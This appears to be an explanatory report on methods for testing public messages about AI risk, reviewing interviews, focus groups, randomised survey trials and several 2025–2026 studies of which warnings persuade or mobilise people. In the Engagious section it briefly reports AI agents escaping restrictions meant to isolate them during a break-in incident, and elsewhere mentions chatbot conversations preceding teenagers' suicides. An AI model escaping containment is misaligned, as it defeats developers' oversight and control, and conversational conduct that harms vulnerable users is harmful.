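Researchers can use think-aloud interviews to find out what people understand from a draft. One person at a time reads the draft and says whatever comes to mind at each sentence, while the interviewer says almost nothing except "keep talking". If a reader stops at "independent inspectors" and wonders whether they come from the AI company, the writer knows which words to change.

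Retelling works better for a film, because talking during it would interrupt it. The researcher puts the draft away and asks, "How would you explain this to a friend who hasn't seen it?" If a viewer remembers the music and the sad child but cannot say what the danger was, the film has moved them without informing them. It helps to decide in advance which points a good retelling must include. For the warning about the state bill, the points might be that some researchers fear losing control of AI, that others think this very unlikely, and that the bill would only partly reduce the danger. If most people leave out the disagreement among experts, the draft doesn't yet produce informed concern, even if its wording is accurate.

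Asking "Did you understand it?" is no substitute, because people judge their own knowledge poorly and may say yes out of politeness.

### The Engagious tests of July and August 2026

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) shows how these methods can change a message about AI. The research firm tested scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, then rewrote the scripts and tested them again on 13 and 20 August.

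The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, whose full extent had become clearer by then. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real.

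It recommends a message that moves from present problems, such as job losses and harm to children, to the break-in, then to possible catastrophes, and finally to regulation. The script proposed six measures: federal testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own AI laws, and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules competently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

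Comparing the two rounds cannot establish that a real incident persuades people better than an executive's opinion, though Engagious may be right about that. Engagious did not publish the number of participants or their dial scores. If each group had eight members, each round would have included 16 conservatives. Suppose the script convinced four of them in July and nine in August. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, even if the participants had not influenced one another.

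The rounds also differed in several ways. Engagious replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is "dehumanizing", and the new script acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction. That acknowledgement alone might have made sceptics more receptive. The August participants may have been more open to the argument from the start if they were new, or more familiar with it if they had taken part before. AI was also in the news throughout those weeks. Coverage of the break-in probably had little direct effect, since most participants had not heard of it, but other stories may have made them more worried. A survey experiment could isolate the effect of the disputed passage by randomly giving people one of two scripts that differ only in that passage.

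Engagious does not say who paid for the research. Its stated aim was to find a way of leading audiences from present concerns to catastrophic risks and then to regulation, so it was hardly testing whether that progression was justified. It also tested an optimistic script about AI and found its arguments weak, but that tells us little unless the script was as strong as one an AI company would write for itself. Before relying on research like this, a campaign should check who sponsored it and ask to see both scripts.

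The July groups supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This finding is also preliminary, but campaigners who want only those measures may not need to frighten anyone. The break-in raises a further problem for campaigners who want people to understand catastrophic risk. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* (2026) describes how the agents escaped restrictions meant to isolate them. Their escape is good evidence that developers can lose control of such systems, but much more would have to happen before such a failure could threaten humanity. Participants who found catastrophe more plausible afterwards may not have been able to explain what else would have to happen. Asking them to retell the argument would have shown whether they could.

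### MIRI's "Do Not Accept"

In November 2026, MIRI launched a campaign that presents the race to superintelligence as terms and conditions the public never agreed to. Its website, *Do not accept*, has a film and a list of statements written as if by the AI companies, starting with "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control." Visitors can refuse the terms by adding their names. MIRI also planned to show the film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York.

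The campaign drew criticism within days on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. In *rcc's Shortform*, the user rcc (2026) welcomed MIRI's investment in public communication but doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. rcc wrote that neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence, and that the film doesn't explain why superintelligence would threaten everything we love. In rcc's view, the film makes viewers feel that human extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence without explaining how it could cause extinction. Viewers have to visit the website for that explanation, and rcc doubted that they would have a reason to.

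Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know from films like *The Terminator* that AI might kill everyone. He thought the name "artificial superintelligence" was fairly self-explanatory, and that many people respond better when the emotion comes before the argument. rcc agreed that emotion is valuable, but said most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots, which makes the Terminator seem very far-fetched. Seth Herd argued that any advertising is better than none, because its absence suggests that few people care.

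A definition would have been easy to add, since Future of Life Institute's *prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines superintelligence in one sentence. rcc also suspected that viewers would confuse the term with President Trump's new name for AI. That confusion would be understandable, because the accord that Trump published in September uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. But Biddulph thought that people who don't follow AI news would not have heard of Trump's term.

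All three were guessing about people who know much less about AI than they do. Twenty individual interviews would have tested most of these guesses before MIRI bought any cinema time. The interviewer should show the film, without introduction, to ordinary cinema-goers who don't follow AI closely. She could then ask them the questions below.

| Question after the film | Answers that would support rcc | Answers that would support Biddulph |
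|---|---|---|
| "What is superintelligence?" | "ChatGPT", "Trump's name for AI" or "no idea" | "An AI much cleverer than people" |
| "What does the film warn about, and how could it happen?" | "We could all die", with no explanation | "Companies might build something smarter than us and be unable to control it" |
| "What are you being asked to do, and why?" | "Something about privacy settings" | "Tell the companies not to build it, because it could kill us" |

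To find out whether people would visit the website, the interviewer could leave each participant alone with a phone for five minutes, then ask what they looked at. If most of the twenty participants gave answers like those in the middle column, MIRI could add two sentences to the film and show the revised version to twenty new people. Interviews can't settle Herd's claim about whether advertising makes an issue look important.

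MIRI should also test how visitors interpret the terms on its website, which it wrote in the voice of the AI companies. One of the terms is "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone." No AI company has put that in its terms, and visitors may not realise that MIRI wrote it. The evidence shown beside it includes the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which calls reducing the risk of extinction a global priority but does not say that extinction is likely. The interviewer could ask who wrote the terms and whether most of the people who signed the statement expect everyone to die. Visitors who answer "the companies" and "yes" will have drawn two conclusions that the evidence on the page does not support.

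### How focus groups mislead

The first person to speak in a focus group can influence what the others say. If a confident man calls an advertisement propaganda, others who found it moving may keep quiet. The moderator should collect private notes written before the discussion, because they help to reveal reactions that people don't voice.

Participants also watch a draft more closely than they would at home. They are paid to sit through it, so researchers can't tell from their reactions whether people would skip it after three seconds. By the end of the evening participants may have spent 90 minutes thinking about AI, so they know much more about it when they judge the last script than when they judged the first. Researchers should change the order from group to group.

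People are poor judges of what would change their minds or make them act. In July the Engagious groups rejected the claim that AI was making people dumber, because participants who used AI didn't think it had that effect on them. They may have been right, but people would probably say the same if AI did have that effect. The replacement claim, that AI is dehumanising, scored much better but is much harder to check. A campaign that keeps rewriting its claims until no participant objects may end up with a script that is easy to agree with but too vague to test.

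Dramatic cases tend to take over a discussion. Trippenbach and colleagues report that participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. This shows that people remember these deaths and care about them, but not that child safety would affect their vote more than food prices, which nobody had asked them to discuss.

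Campaign staff often watch focus groups live and remember the participants who said what they hoped to hear. Two people who did not write the draft should read the transcripts separately and note every misunderstanding before they compare lists. Before the sessions, staff should also write down what would make them abandon the draft, because this will be harder to do after they have heard encouraging comments.

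## Testing drafts in survey experiments

Twenty interviews could show MIRI whether cinema-goers follow its film, but not how many change their minds. To find that out, a campaign has to show its draft to many more people and compare them with similar people who haven't seen it. The difference between the two groups is the treatment effect. Several tests of AI messages have had no comparison group, which probably makes the messages look more effective than they are.

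### Tests without a control group

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys from 2023, each of 50 American or Dutch adults. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

People who answer the same question twice may change their answer even if the article didn't influence them. They have had longer to think, and being asked again suggests that they should reconsider their first answer. Suppose a control group had read about gardening instead and had moved from 13.5 to 16 percent. The AI material would then account for only 4.3 of the 6.8 points. There was no such group, so the real figure is unknown.

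The researchers also asked people, before and after, to list events that could cause human extinction. They counted a success whenever AI appeared for the first time or moved up the list, which happened with 40 percent of participants on average. They grouped people who moved AI down the list with those who left it in place, so random changes could only add to the successes. In any case, someone who has just watched a video about AI is likely to mention it. The answers people gave beforehand are more informative. One of the researchers wrote in the discussion below the summary that over 90 percent of people had not mentioned AI or robots.

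Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts about catastrophic risk and then said how it had affected their views. Seventy-nine percent said they had become more concerned, and about 80 percent said they now supported federal regulation more.

Here the readers themselves judged how much they had changed. They could easily guess which answer the researcher hoped for, and friends would have been particularly inclined to give it. Wilson concluded that short explanations are highly effective, and reported a medium effect on concern (a Cohen's f of 0.228). But that number measures how much readers' answers differed between the four texts, not how much reading any of them changed people. The value for regulation was 0.176, but with 100 readers, four identical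 texts would typically produce about 0.17 by chance.

At a Harvard book talk in March 2026, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, and then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares survey answers from before and after the event for the 89 of about 180 attendees who completed both surveys. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. The main problem with this result is that the respondents were all drawn from the audience of a book talk.

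That rise looks larger than it was because people chose from wide bands, such as 40 to 60 percent. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer twice. People who attend a talk on a book with that title also differ from the general public. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of voters in a national poll in 2023.

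Nine of the 15 people who said they had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. This may mean that such talks mainly affect newcomers, but Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, which could have influenced the answers. They acknowledge that attendees chose to come and may have felt pressure to report a higher risk. Their statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for the overall rise but cannot rule out either bias.

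A control group accounts for any effect of asking twice, since both groups answer twice. The campaign still needs a representative sample, because volunteers may not resemble the public, and a survey that mixes questions about AI with others, so that it is harder for readers to guess what the researcher wants.

### What rankings and ratings measure

The National Communication Association points out that running a small version of a campaign is slow and expensive, so designers often look for a cheaper alternative to an experiment. Two common ones are asking people to rank messages and asking people to rate them.

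In a MaxDiff survey, each person sees a few messages at a time, often four or five, and picks the most and least convincing. The survey repeats this with different combinations until it has covered the whole list. The simplest score for a message is:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

If a message appeared 300 times, and people picked it as best 120 times and as worst 45 times, its score is (120 − 45)/300, or 0.25. Scores range from −1 to 1. Polling firms often analyze the same choices with a statistical model that also accounts for which messages appeared together in each set.

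*Perceived effectiveness of text-based tobacco control messages among Chinese young people* applies the same subtraction to a survey of 147 people. A warning that smoking causes several cancers ranked first, with a score of 0.285, because 29.9 percent of participants picked it as the most effective message and 1.4 percent as the least effective. A warning about asthma scored 0.007 because hardly anyone picked it either way. A score near zero can also hide strong disagreement, as the average line in a dial test can, so it helps to look at both percentages.

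MaxDiff is useful when people would otherwise rate every message eight out of ten. But respondents pick one best and one worst message from every set, so if all messages appear equally often, the scores average zero even when none of the messages work.

The method measures which message people pick, not how it affects them. People may pick a message because they already agree with it, just as they may turn up the dial in a dial test. A message about a bill in their state might rank lower but lead more of them to call their senator, because they hadn't heard of the bill.

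Ratings of perceived effectiveness have a similar weakness. *Developing the Message Assessment Scale for Tobacco Prevention Campaigns* describes a typical set of six questions, which ask whether an advertisement is powerful, meaningful, informative, convincing, attention-grabbing and worth remembering. In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, collected 151 comparisons of two messages in which researchers had measured both how persuasive people thought the messages were and their actual effects. The message that people thought more persuasive had the larger effect in 58 percent of cases. Guessing would be right half the time, and the difference could be due to chance.

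Several tobacco researchers objected. Davis and Duke (2018) argued in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns* that the success of real campaigns supports using ratings to plan them. But a campaign can succeed because all its drafts were good, even if the ratings didn't help choose between them.

Defenders of ratings could also cite their correlations with attitudes and behavior. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) found an average correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes. Seth Noar and colleagues later combined six studies that followed people over time and found a correlation of 0.20 between ratings of tobacco messages and quitting.

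O'Keefe replied that these correlations compare people, whereas a campaign has to compare messages. Suppose three people read draft A and three others read draft B. Each person rates the draft out of ten and, a week later, rates how likely they are to call their senator on the same scale.

| Draft | Ratings of the draft | Likelihood of calling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 6 and 4 (average 6) | 6, 4 and 2 (average 4) |
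| B | 7, 5 and 3 (average 5) | 7, 5 and 3 (average 5) |

Across the six people, the correlation between rating and likelihood of calling is 0.83. Yet draft A got higher ratings, while draft B made people more likely to call. This could easily happen in practice, because people who already worry about AI may like any warning and be likely to call whichever one they read.

Ratings can still distinguish very different messages. In Noar, Gottfredson and Vereen (2021), *Development of the UNC Perceived Message Effectiveness Scale for Youth*, 623 American adolescents rated real tobacco prevention advertisements above control videos. Distinguishing advertisements from control videos is much easier than choosing between two competent drafts.

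O'Keefe's 58 percent may also somewhat understate how well ratings predict persuasiveness. When two messages are almost equally persuasive, a small experiment will often pick the wrong one, and even perfect ratings would then appear to be wrong. A campaign can reasonably use ratings to eliminate drafts that people find confusing or insulting, but it should choose among the rest by experiment.

### Running a randomised trial

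Suppose the group supporting the state bill on AI safety tests has two drafts of its leaflet. It recruits a sample of the state's adults, and a computer randomly gives each person draft A, draft B or a control message of similar length on an unrelated topic, such as recycling. Everyone then answers the same questions. If 50 percent of the control group and 55 percent of draft A's readers support the bill, draft A's estimated treatment effect is five percentage points.

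An unrelated control message is better than no message because it takes as much of people's time and patience as the drafts do. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested presidential campaign advertisements using a car insurance advertisement as the control.

Coppock and colleagues checked whether some advertisements drove away more viewers than others, because on average 42 percent of the people who started their surveys didn't finish. They found no sign of this, but it could easily happen with a frightening message. If 1,000 people start reading draft A, half of whom support the bill, and 100 opponents close the page in irritation, support among the remaining readers rises to 56 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. The group should report how many people each draft lost and try to get answers from those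 who stop reading.

The group should also choose its main outcome in advance, and preferably publish the choice before collecting data. If a draft has no effect and the group measures ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5 percent test for statistical significance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A group that picks its outcome afterwards could report that result honestly and still mislead itself and others into thinking the draft had an effect.

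Finally, the group should survey the same people again after a few weeks, without mentioning the leaflet. The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that about half of such effects persist, but it based this estimate on earlier research and didn't follow up its own participants.

Studies of political campaigns are less encouraging. In *What Campaigns Need to Know*, Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact almost never persuades meaningful numbers of voters in general elections. They write that any early persuasion has "decayed" by election day (quoted in Coppock, Green and Porter 2022). Coppock, Green and Porter ran a field experiment with advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and found only a small effect on vote share. Effects on views about AI might last longer, because people have no lifelong party loyalty to return to, or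 fade faster, because people rarely think about the subject.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial with too few people will usually miss a real effect. The number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of the control group that supports the bill, and p₂ is the share of the draft's readers who do. The 1.96 sets the significance level, which is the chance of declaring an effect when the draft has none, at 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect, at 80 percent.

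When both shares are close to a half, the part in square brackets is about 0.5. Detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent therefore takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.05², or about 1,570 people per group. A rise from 50 to 52 percent takes about 9,800 per group. In general, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

The Oxford dissertation on fear and hope had about 300 readers per group, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Its failure to find a clear difference between its three articles' effects on support for a federal agency is therefore unsurprising.

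Comparing two drafts takes more participants than showing that one draft works. If draft A raises support by five points and draft B by three, the experiment has to detect a two-point difference, which requires 9,800 readers for each draft. Follow-up surveys also need large samples. If half of a five-point effect remains after a month, detecting it requires about 6,300 people in each group. If 30 percent of participants don't come back, each group has to start with about 9,000.

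Wilson paid $125.71 for the 80 participants who came from an online platform, or $1.57 each. At that price, a trial with two groups of 1,570 would cost about $4,900, and one with two groups of 9,800 would cost about $31,000. A representative sample of one state would cost more.

A group can save money by asking participants about their views before showing them anything, then again afterward. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first set removes much of the variation between people, so the experiment needs only about half as many participants. The comparison remains fair because the control group also answers twice. It is better to ask the first questions several days in advance, so that people don't repeat their answers just to seem consistent.

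A group that cannot afford thousands of participants should test drafts based on very different ideas, because it has little chance of finding out whether "dangerous" works better than "risky".

### Why the winning draft disappoints

Suppose ten drafts would each raise support for a bill from 50 to 53 percent. An organization tests each draft on 400 people and shows another 400 a control message. By chance, the share of supporters in a group of 400 will typically be about 2.5 points too high or too low. At least one draft will probably go to unusually sympathetic readers and look better than the rest. On average, the draft with the best result will appear to raise support by almost seven points, although its true effect is three.

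The group would then promise its donors more than twice the effect it can deliver. It might also conclude that the winning draft won because of its opening joke, although all ten drafts were equally good.

According to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, the largest estimate in any week of the presidential advertising experiments was a gain of 0.432 points on a five-point scale of how favourably people saw the candidate. That was nearly nine times the average across all the experiments, 0.049. Much of the difference was probably luck, so someone who had seen only that week's result would probably have overestimated the advertisement's effect.

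The best remedy is to test the winning draft again on new people and report only the second result. If the budget covers 4,000 participants, the group could use half of them to choose among the drafts and save the other half for the second test.

### What political campaigns' experiments found

Pooled experiments on political advertising can give an AI group some idea of what to expect. Coppock and colleagues tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. On average, the advertisements changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats and Republicans responded about equally.

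*How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on a much larger collection of experiments. Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for mainly Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, gave the researchers the results of all 146 of its experiments from 2018 and 2020, which covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Because the researchers had the whole archive, campaigns could not leave out unfavorable results.

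The average advertisement changed voting intentions by 2.3 points in the 2018 elections for Congress and other offices below the presidency. In 2020 the figure was 1.2 points for those offices and 0.8 for the presidency. The effect was smallest in the presidential race, probably because voters already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Campaigns about AI may have larger effects, since few people have thought much about superintelligence, but that is a guess.

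Hewitt and colleagues also estimated how much the advertisements' true effects varied, excluding variation due to chance. The standard deviations were 1.4 points in 2018, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two kinds of race in 2020. (The article printed the first figure as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.) These differences are small, but advertisements were commonly 50% more or 50% less persuasive than the average.

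The researchers had assistants record features of each advertisement, such as its tone, speaker, emotional appeal and use of facts. None of these reliably predicted which advertisements worked. Some were linked to larger effects in 2018 but not in 2020. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reached a similar conclusion from 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's case. A campaign therefore has to test its own drafts, and should be wary of any rule that one way of talking about AI always works best.

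Hewitt and colleagues simulated the value of testing and concluded that a campaign might do best to spend more than 10 percent of its media budget on experiments, because a better advertisement makes the rest of the money more effective.

The benefit of testing depends heavily on how much the drafts vary in effect. Suppose a group tests five drafts on 1,000 people each and runs the winner. If the drafts vary as much as the 2018 advertisements did, the winner's true effect will average about 3.4 points, compared with 2.3 for a draft picked at random. If they vary as little as the 2020 presidential advertisements did, testing will raise the average only from 0.8 to just under 0.9.

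The same figures give a rough way to mark down a winner when there is no money for a second test. The group multiplies the winner's lead over the average draft by the share of the variation that is real:

expected true lead = observed lead × (true SD)² / [(true SD)² + (chance error)²]

With 400 readers per draft, the standard error of each draft's measured effect is 2.5 points. If the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, a draft that scores four points above the average is probably only about one point better than average (4 × 1.4² / (1.4² + 2.5²)).

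### Testing messages that people can ignore

Anat Shenker-Osorio, a messaging consultant who works with progressive campaigns, thinks such trials have misled campaigns. In *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight* (2025), she writes that "a message that nobody hears cannot persuade them". Survey companies pay participants to watch, whereas most people see political messages while scrolling or cooking, and try to avoid them. A typical trial shows a message once, without the opponent's reply, and doesn't measure whether people remember or repeat it. She thinks this favours messages that sound like a reasonable adult making a solid argument, which few people would stop to hear.

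She gives the example of attacks on John Kerry's military record in the 2004 presidential election, which tested badly at first but, in her view, damaged him through constant repetition. In 2008, opponents of a ban on same-sex marriage in California followed their research by leaving gay couples out of their advertisements, and lost. Later campaigns featured couples and used the slogan "Love Is Love". These cases show that campaigns can succeed with messages that tested badly and fail with ones that tested well, but they don't show that different advertisements would have changed the results.

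Researchers who run these trials accept part of the objection. Hewitt and colleagues divided survey effects by about 100 to estimate the effects of advertising outside a survey. This reduction would matter little for choosing between drafts if it were the same for every draft, but some drafts are easier to ignore than others. Suppose draft A changes the minds of 4 percent of those who watch it, but only one person in ten stops scrolling to watch. Draft B changes the minds of 2 percent of its viewers, and three in ten stop. A standard trial would rank draft A higher, even though draft B persuades 0.6 percent of everyone who comes across it and draft A only 0.4 percent.

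A better trial can also measure whether people pay attention to a draft. The group could put each draft in an imitation social media feed, let people scroll through it, and later survey everyone who had the chance to see the draft, including those who didn't stop. It could show half of them an opposing message afterwards. Coppock and colleagues similarly showed some participants two advertisements, sometimes with competing messages. The group could also ask people a week later to retell the message, and count how many had shared it. The large climate experiment showed that sharing and belief need to be measured separately.

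Campaigners who expect repetition to make a weak draft more persuasive can test this on a small scale. They can show the draft once to one random group and five times over a month to another, then compare the two groups' support for the bill. No survey can reproduce months of repetition by friends and newspapers, so a campaign can study that only in the field.

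## Which AI risk messages have tested best

Campaigners disagree about whether to open with extinction or with dangers closer to everyday life. Several organisations have tested such messages since 2025, and their results seem to conflict. Extinction came last in two rankings, but in three academic experiments stories about an AI catastrophe made people more worried about one. The tests measured different things, and some of their sponsors had a stake in the results.

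### Eighteen messages compared in the United States

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey was a joint project of the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 MaxDiff questions, each with four randomly chosen messages.

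Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages on the other three themes as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was second from last in some groups and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

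Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain large gaps between themes. The small number of messages is a bigger problem. One of the three mental health messages was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Respondents disliked it so much that it pulled down the theme's average, which was about zero without it. Different messages about extinction might also have scored much better or worse.

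The result for weapons of mass destruction is hard to reconcile with the argument that people avoid reminders of death, since such weapons could kill millions. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that security worries raised the score. Another possible reason is that people know what a bomb does, but when they read about extinction they wonder how a computer program could kill them.

This survey shows which of these 18 messages Americans preferred. It had no control group and gave respondents no chance to act, so the paper goes too far in presenting the results as evidence of what "truly drives action".

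### A British trial of willingness to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial that came closer to measuring action. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index with a maximum of 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

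Environmental harms scored exactly 100, so the lab probably set the most mobilising harm at 100 and scaled the others to match. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers would act, and the size of the real gap depends on what zero represents. Suppose the lab measured willingness to act on a five-point scale and set zero at 3.00, the average among people who had read nothing. If people who read about environmental harms averaged 3.35 and people who read about extinction averaged 3.05, the index scores would be 100 and 14, although the averages differed by only 0.3 points. If zero instead meant that nobody would act, extinction would be about a seventh as mobilising as environmental harms. A campaign needs the original averages before it acts on this ranking.

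The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned for eight groups of participants. If the British trial used eight groups, each had about 430 people. With groups of that size and roughly a quarter of people signing, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about eight percentage points or more, so harms with similar results could easily rank in a different order if it were repeated. The reported petition total also covers all participants, so it doesn't show which harm produced the signatures.

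Social Change Lab wanted to help AI safety campaigners, but it does not seem to have set out to discredit talk of extinction. Before the trial, a member of the lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025), regretting that protests so far had addressed specific harms instead of larger systemic risks. The lab listed the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders.

The forum post adds that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. If the lab randomly assigned texts and not emotions, this is a correlation. Politically active people may get angry more easily and also sign more petitions. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* analysed almost 1.3 million posts on X that linked to about 25,000 petitions. Outrage was associated with wider sharing but not with more signatures. A group that writes angrier posts may therefore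 reach more people without collecting more signatures.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the damage that AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi published the results in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

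The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophic risks. The experiments were large and randomised, so they are good evidence that people can take in a warning about extinction and still care about present harms such as biased hiring software.

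The evidence that extinction stories don't distract individuals from other AI harms is weaker when applied to politics. Survey respondents can consider every danger in turn, but a legislative committee may have time for only one hearing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how extinction stories affect institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Groups that lobby officials therefore still have to consider the risk of distraction, though advertisers can mostly set it aside.

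### Messages that helped a party

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* draws on many more messages than the other tests. The firm, headed by David Shor, combined survey experiments from between January 2025 and March 2026 that tested more than 1,000 videos in the style of social media and influencer posts. It measured how much each video raised support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI raised that support more than videos on other topics.

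One example claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years and accuses corporations of wanting to keep all the profits. It then promises anyone who loses their job to AI a new job, free health care and protection from losing their home. The script gives no source for the 75 percent. The promise of health care may also have led viewers to see Democrats more favorably, so the result doesn't show that the warning about jobs persuaded them.

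The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has criticised the tests for serving a party. The criticism is correct, since Blue Rose measured success by support for Democrats. That doesn't make the experiments wrong, but it limits what other campaigns can learn from them. A group that needs both parties couldn't tell from Blue Rose's chart whether a video that wins votes for Democrats also convinces Republican viewers that AI regulation is a Democratic cause.

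Two of the firm's poll questions show that mentioning AI can affect people's answers. In March 2026, 52 percent of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose their job in the next year, while 56 percent were concerned about such a loss "because of artificial intelligence". Anyone who fears losing a job to AI should also fear losing a job, so the second figure could not be higher if respondents answered consistently. Naming a cause may have made the loss easier to picture.

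The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to explain social issues, gives very different advice. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* recommends moving away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and toward explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. FrameWorks wants people to understand the subject, while Blue Rose was looking for votes, so each could be right for its own goal.

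FrameWorks also filtered its frames before testing them. Researchers brainstormed metaphors, values and issue frames, then asked experts and project partners which ones were apt and usable (FrameWorks Institute, *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). This weeds out clumsy ideas, but a frame that the partners disliked would probably have been dropped before anyone tested whether it worked.

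### Why the rankings differ

The tests used different outcomes, and only some of them compared readers with people who had seen something else.

| Test | What participants did | Outcome | Result for extinction or catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Chose among short messages | Which message they found most compelling | Last of six themes |
| Social Change Lab | Read about harms from AI | Willingness to act | Last, with 14 out of 100 |
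| Hoes and Gilardi | Read headlines | Concern about different risks | Raised concern about catastrophe |
| Oxford dissertation on fear and hope | Read an article | Estimated risk and support for policies | Raised both |
| Blue Rose Research | Watched a video | Support for Democrats | No separate result |

A message can come first on one outcome and last on another. Suppose 1,000 people read a leaflet about jobs, 1,000 read one about extinction and 1,000 read neither. Among those who read neither, 700 worry about jobs and 400 about extinction. The jobs leaflet raises the number worried about jobs to 730, and the extinction leaflet raises the number worried about extinction to 500. The extinction leaflet does better on concern, because it added 100 worried people and the jobs leaflet added 30. But if 60 readers of the jobs leaflet sign a petition and only 40 readers of the extinction leaflet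 do, the jobs leaflet does better on signatures.

This could easily happen with real messages. Most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a message about jobs is easy to agree with but can change few minds. Its readers may also see more easily what a petition for regulation could achieve.

Support for a policy is another separate outcome, and it depends on the policy. Respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) saw pairs of proposed regulations and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. A campaign could offer the same choices to people who had read its leaflet and to a control group, to test whether the leaflet made readers give more weight to safety.

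The tests also used different lists of messages. Environmental harm came first in Britain but was not among the six themes in the American test. Damage to relationships scored only 38 in Britain, while children came second in America. These themes overlap, since a story about a teenager who falls in love with a chatbot could belong to either. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The main finding common to both tests is that extinction, as they worded it, is a poor way to get the general public to act.

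### The case for leading with present harms

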